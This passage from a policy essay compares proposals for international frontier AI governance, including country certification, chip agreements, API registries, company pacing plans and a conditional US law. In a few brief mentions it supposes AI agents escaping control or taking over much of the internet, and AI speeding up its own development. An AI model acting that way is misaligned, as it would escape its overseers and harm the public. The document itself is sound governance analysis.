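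Standards bodies are also slow. A new ISO standard typically takes about three years. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a compute threshold in the first draft would be 27 times too lenient by publication. ISO could more usefully define how to measure training compute or describe an incident, and leave the thresholds to regulators who can change them quickly.

### Certifying countries

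Trager and colleagues drew on the aviation and money-laundering cases, along with the rules for shipping, to design a system for civilian frontier AI. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. It would work in five steps:

1. The organisation agrees on minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
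3. The organisation checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of any goods whose production involved AI from an uncertified country. They can also refuse to export chips and other inputs to it.
5. A country that does not apply these trade restrictions can lose its own certificate.

The fifth step addresses a common problem with sanctions, which is that each government would usually prefer that another bear the cost of punishing a violator. Here a government that fails to punish a violator puts its own trade at risk, so enforcement happens by default.

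As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre with 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. One with 900 would need about 32 days, so licensing only data centres would miss some models above the threshold.

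The design avoids much of the conflict between inspection and secrecy because American officials would inspect OpenAI and Chinese officials would inspect DeepSeek. Small countries without expert regulators could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter version of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the regime and use trade to attract the rest.

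Its main weakness is that the most powerful countries have divergent interests in AI. Trager and colleagues contrast this with aviation safety and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, where the permanent members of the UN Security Council have similar interests. They suggest reserving seats on the board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give them influence over their own certification.

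If the system had started in 2026 without the United States, which had no federal law for the organisation to certify, the European Union would have had to refuse any goods made with help from ChatGPT or Claude, including many of its own companies' imports. No European government would have done this. The threat is credible against small countries, as it is in aviation, but small countries do not train frontier models.

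Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban. A plane's country of registration is visible, but officers could not tell from a finished car which AI model its engineers used. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and expect export control rules to need further development. Restrictions on chips would be easier to apply, and a first version of the system could rely on them alone.

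National regulators would be the other weak point. In aviation, ICAO's audits can expose a careless national authority, and so can crashes, which are hard to hide. If a government certified its own leading AI developer too leniently, outsiders might not find out until one of the developer's models had caused harm.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Any such certificate would need tests that different countries accept. The main forum for developing them is a network of government institutes that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the missing word. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices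 on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing.

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and Chinese research institutions formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

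At the start, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 together to find out how to make their results comparable. The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is meant for outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers four subjects:

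- how to define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks
- how to keep results comparable, for example by using the same settings and scoring rules
- how to draw out a model's full ability, so that a poor result does not simply reflect a poor attempt
- how to run tests, keep records and find errors

Individual institutes have published on harder questions. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute examined how to test a whole AI system as people use it, not just the model inside it. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or computing power to start with light tests whose results could change a decision.

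The guidance has no legal force and sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. It could still supply a testing method, which the White House Accord does not prescribe. If American auditors and European regulators both used the network's guidance, a developer could give both the same test results, much as banks could report capital on one basis after 1988.

American support for the network has limits. NIST (2026) welcomed a "preliminary consensus" on automated tests that reflected much of its own work, but said that the American institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". Members can still share test methods, but they would probably find it harder to agree that an American model is too dangerous to release.

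Chinese developers can read and follow the guidance despite China's absence. But the institutes build trust in one another's results by running tests together and examining where the results differ, and China's institutions do not take part. This would make a treaty that relied on national testing harder to operate.

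## Proposals that start with the United States and add China and Europe

US leadership and a joint arrangement can also be stages of one plan. Between 2024 and 2026, several authors proposed that one government or group should move first and use something it controls to bring in the others. Their plans differ in who goes first, what the others gain by joining and what happens if they refuse. Refusal is the hardest part to plan for, because a plan that doesn't address it may never get past its first stage.

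### Belfield's four institutions

The most detailed plan is by Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote it in September 2024, when President Biden's order on frontier AI was still in force, and posted it in July 2025, when it was not. He describes four institutions:

1. **Domestic rules.** Developers notify their government before a training run above about 10^26 FLOP. Later they may have to submit a risk assessment first, or wait for approval. Auditors check the largest data centres, and regulators can hold back a model that fails its tests.
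2. **An International AI Agency.** The agency sets common safeguards, monitors compliance and helps to share the benefits of AI. It grows out of the network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with the agency's safeguards.
4. **A US-led allied project.** The United States, its allies and leading Western companies pool their money to train frontier models under heavy security. Agreements with adversaries come last.

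The agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, whereas Trager and colleagues would have an international body certify countries. Belfield expects inspections to come late. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed its model text on inspections only in the early 1970s. He thinks the institutions he proposes may also take years or decades, and a fixed compute threshold would be long out of date by then.

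The chip agreement could start sooner, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A first register of chips would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would follow, and then chips that can prove their location or that stop working unless their permission is regularly renewed. Belfield and his co-authors estimated elsewhere that the chips covered make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield argues that members would have their own reasons to enforce the agreement, because they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by having no rules.

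For the fourth institution, Belfield compares an allied project with a private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. In his own judgement, the allied project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The United States would make the main decisions and consult its allies, who would have some leverage because it needs their chips and machines. If it shut them out, they could in theory build a rival project, though Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American protection to do so.

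European countries would take part as allies at every stage, but China would not. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger about export controls and Western fear of espionage. He rules China out of the allied project altogether because of the risk of theft. The project would instead try to reassure Beijing by sharing edited test results and perhaps admitting inspectors. Its many partners would also find it harder to hide a training run than a single government would.

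### Could certified access to chips win China over?

Belfield concedes that China might see the chip agreement as hostile. He replies that American controls already cut China off from the best chips, while his agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. He also argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them quickly, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying.

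The evidence that the United States can use chips as leverage over China is weaker, since China has already passed up Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy. Belfield also acknowledges that his scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is some evidence that they can.

Belfield's fourth institution, the allied project, also weakens what his third offers China. The project could get preferential or even exclusive access to the newest chips, leaving others to buy the previous generation. Belfield writes that both institutions would continue to keep China from competing at the cutting edge. China would therefore be accepting foreign supervision in return for older chips of a kind it has already declined, and the certificate would come from an agency in which it probably had no seat.

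A better offer would give China a seat and a quota of the newest chips, kept at sites open to inspection. The quota would have to be large to tempt China. A million more H100s would have increased China's stock at the end of 2025 by half and raised its share of the world's computing power from about 9 to about 13 per cent. The United States would have to decide whether Chinese compliance was worth giving a rival that much help.

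The incentive should work better on Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips and have few alternatives. The European Union already has a frontier AI law and would need little more than to have it recognized. The United States, however, has lacked the first of Belfield's institutions since Biden's order was revoked, so an honest agency could not have certified it in 2026.

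### Brundage and Werner's deal with China

Belfield left agreements with China until last, but Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, and Grace Werner wanted one soon. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, April 2025) argued that the United States should keep competing with China while negotiating guardrails against catastrophe.

They start from the view that China will have very powerful AI whatever Washington does. China has enough skilled engineers and lacks only computing power, and export controls can delay its access to that but not prevent it forever. Each tenfold increase in computing power also brings a much smaller increase in performance, so the United States cannot count on gaining a large lead. They reject the idea, which they attribute to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that the United States alone could have very advanced AI. If both countries will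 have dangerous models, each needs the other to control its own models.

They considered President Trump a plausible negotiator. In his first term he had preferred deals based on shared interests to those based on shared values. If he no longer made a liberal world order a priority, one old source of friction with Beijing would matter less. He had also described AI as "the rabbit that gets away", which they took as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control.

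To persuade China to join, the United States would assure Beijing that it did not mean to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. Without that assurance, Brundage and Werner feared, China might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or merge its AI industry into one national champion. The two countries would probably check each other's commitments by tracking computing power. As a precedent, Brundage and Werner cited the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests.

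Trump proved willing to negotiate, but his talks with Xi in 2026 settled few details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* offers one explanation. Without government agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Distrust is a more basic cause, but the lack of such agencies is easier to correct.

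Brundage and Werner's own example of DeepSeek also raises a problem for their method of checking compliance. They credit the company with getting strong results from few chips, and the fewer chips a developer needs, the less inspectors learn by tracking them. If China refused a deal, the United States would presumably go on competing, as it does now. The European Union has no role in their plan, except perhaps as one of the allies that a responsible America would attract.

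### Bayer's "level zero"

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Judit Bayer (2025), who teaches media and international law in Budapest, looked to the European Union to make the first move. She was writing in July 2025, when the great powers could not agree on AI and even the United States and Europe had drifted apart. She saw governments divided between liberal and non-liberal, and between those that favour companies and those that favour the wider public. A treaty that takes sides in either division will lose members.

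She therefore proposed starting at "level zero", with an agreement only to prevent a global catastrophe, such as an autonomous AI getting out of control. She compared the threat to an alien invasion, which might make governments set aside their feuds. The agreement would leave out human rights and constitutional values. A new body, the Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO), would oversee the development of very advanced AI, set basic safety requirements and respond to crises. Governments would have a veto over the basic standards, but companies, research institutes and civil society groups would also be members.

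GAITO's power would come from controlling application programming interfaces, or APIs, the connections through which other software uses a model:

1. GAITO keeps a central register of the interfaces to highly capable models.
2. A company that wants to offer such an interface signs a contract to follow the standards and enforce them on its users.
3. Anyone who breaks the terms can lose access. Member states do the enforcing.

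Bayer bases her proposal on ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names and can disable a non-compliant address. But ICANN controls a single list that everyone uses, whereas Bayer admits that nothing physical limits the number of interfaces. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's interface at all. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so control over interfaces would be weak where American export controls are also weak. It would also miss models that a company is still testing, such as those in the Hugging Face breach.

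The narrow scope she proposes is a better idea than the leverage she relies on. The incident channel agreed in 2026 is a small version of her crisis response, and it did not require the two presidents to agree on values. But she goes too far in concluding that if states cannot agree even at level zero, some of them plan to use autonomous AI against their adversaries. A government might refuse because it doubted that the others would comply.

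### OpenAI's proposal for a US-led body

On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. He compared it to the IAEA, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. He suggested building it by linking the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, with similar institutes abroad.

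OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier taken a harder line on China, calling in July 2024 for a US-led coalition to keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI (Fortune, 2024). By the 2026 summit in India, he thought the world might need "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He raised the idea of an international forum on 17 June at a G7 lunch attended by company heads and heads of government (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026).

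OpenAI set out the order of events in July. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described a sequence that he calls "reverse federalism":

1. American states pass matching laws on safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits.
2. Congress turns these into a national standard, and CAISI leads the testing of the most advanced models.
3. The United States uses that standard as the basis for an international framework.

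The reward for joining would be access to AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Altman would make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Those that refused would presumably go without it. The offer could persuade India or Kenya, but it would give China less than the chips in Belfield's proposal, because Chinese developers produce comparable models within months.

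It is also unclear whether OpenAI still wants China in the body. Lehane's July article calls for a framework based on democratic values and does not mention China. Linking the existing institutes would not bring China in, because it does not belong to their network. The White House's rejection of global governance is another obstacle.

Altman's forum has no clear means of enforcement. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the G7 accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. These conditions would bring the forum closer to Altman's stated aim of guarding against commercial pressure for "unsafe racing".

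### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

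The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. They wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted an international effort because no single company or country could slow down alone.

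The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws wanted faster action, and on 4 September they called on the companies to agree immediately on a joint pacing framework (New York State Assembly (2026)). Each company's restraint would then depend on its rivals' restraint, as each country's would under a treaty.

A week later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

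1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training methods and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because the law may prevent some agreements between competitors.
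3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei does not insist on the order of the steps and expects some to be much harder than others. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

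Amodei thinks slowing down by even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing. These claims are compatible only if China slows down too or falls further behind. With an American lead of four to ten months, the democracies could not slow down by a year on their own without letting China overtake them. The second step can therefore provide some months, but the year or two Amodei wants depends on the third.

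Amodei offers China little in return for cooperating. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, restates the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Under his 2024 plan for a coalition of democracies, rivals could expect a share of AI's benefits if they gave up the race. Under the new proposal, their main reward would be a safer world and American restraint. If they refused, chip controls would have to preserve the lead that any Western slowdown depended on.

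Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed the September essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times saw the essay as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". In the November essay, which focused more on American law, Amodei asked for legislation on risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing in general.

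| Proposal | Who moves first | What brings others in | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Governments with domestic rules, then the United States and its allies | Advanced chips | No advanced chips |
| Brundage and Werner | The United States, by approaching China | Reassurance and shared danger | Competition continues |
| Bayer | The European Union | A narrow text without disputed values; access to APIs | Loss of access |
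| Lehane | American states, then Congress | Access to American AI | No access |
| Amodei | Anthropic, then companies in democracies | Mutual restraint | Chip controls protect the lead |

### The companies' interests and reasons

OpenAI and Anthropic would profit from some of the rules they propose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. Limits that slowed every company equally could preserve Anthropic's lead. Action against distillation would hamper cheaper Chinese competitors, and a forum that distributed American AI would bring OpenAI customers.

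Predictable rules are also worth money to AI companies. By late July the government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). A company facing such interventions would naturally prefer a testing procedure with known deadlines. The uniform state laws Lehane wants would also reduce OpenAI's costs, though he says that inconsistent rules hurt small companies most and that federal experts are better placed to test for national security threats.

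The companies mainly argue that a developer that slows down alone loses customers and influence to less careful rivals, so even a sincere one needs rules that bind its competitors. This argument does not depend on the companies' honesty. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but disputes that the industry should police itself. Lehane also writes that democratic governments should make the critical decisions.

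A company's willingness to accept burdens is better evidence than its motives. OpenAI asked for compulsory government testing while the White House was preparing a voluntary scheme. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators before its rivals did, and Altman then made the same promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes a broad federal override of state laws, but he objects that Anthropic encourages everyone else to race by trying to lead the field in order to set a good example. Outside enforcement would make it less important which side is right.

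### A conditional American rule

Congress could try to get around the fear of acting alone by writing the other powers' response into American law. Suppose that the United States is six months ahead of China and passes a rule with this timetable:

- **At once:** American developers must test their models, report incidents and limit the growth of their training runs. This slows their progress by 10 per cent.
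- **Month 12:** China and the European Union must each have published an equivalent draft law and allowed a trial inspection. If either has not, the American rule lapses.
- **Month 24:** If both laws are in force, all three powers tighten their limits and progress falls to half its normal speed. If not, the American rule lapses.

China has an incentive to wait during the first year, because its developers work at full speed while American developers do not, and the American lead shrinks by 1.2 months. The European Union has less to do, since it can ask the United States to accept the AI Act as equivalent.

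The deadline at month 12 encourages promises that are easy to make. By publishing a draft law, China could keep American developers under their limit for another year and gain a further 1.2 months. The trial inspection is meant to make such a promise harder to make. Because the European Union's consent is also necessary, it could demand something in return, such as guaranteed access to American models. Russia was in a similar position under the Kyoto Protocol.

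The month 24 deadline could lead governments to pass laws in the final week without inspectors to enforce them. Developers in the United States, China and the European Union would also have a reason to begin their largest training runs before the tighter limits applied.

By then the American lead would be down to 3.6 months. If China refused to join, American developers would return to full speed and the lead would stay at 3.6 months. If China joined and both countries moved at half speed, China would take 7.2 months to close the same gap in ability. Joining would therefore leave China further behind in time, so it would need another reason to accept, such as fear of its own models or a supply of chips. The lapse of the American law would protect the United States from a lasting handicap, but it would put little pressure on Beijing because it would only return China to its situation before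 the law.

American opponents of the rule would also have a reason to hope that China refused. If the president decided whether a foreign law was equivalent, a president who disliked the rule could end it by rejecting a Chinese law that was in fact equivalent. To prevent this, Congress would need to define equivalence in advance and perhaps let a technical panel judge it.

The design works better if Congress separates testing and incident reports from limits on the pace of development. Testing and incident reports protect Americans whatever China does, and they mostly add a fixed delay, so they should not lapse. Limits on pace should begin only when China's begin, so that China has nothing to gain by waiting. The first three of Amodei's principles for legislation would then apply at once and the limits on pace would wait for China, although he wants all five in American law.

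The European Union could have another year to adopt the limits on speed, because its developers are too far behind to exploit the delay. During that year it could bargain over the terms, but it could not stop the United States and China from starting. The limits could then expire every year unless each party confirmed that the others were complying. Inspectors would have to keep working between these annual reviews, because a government that had just passed one would be tempted to cheat.
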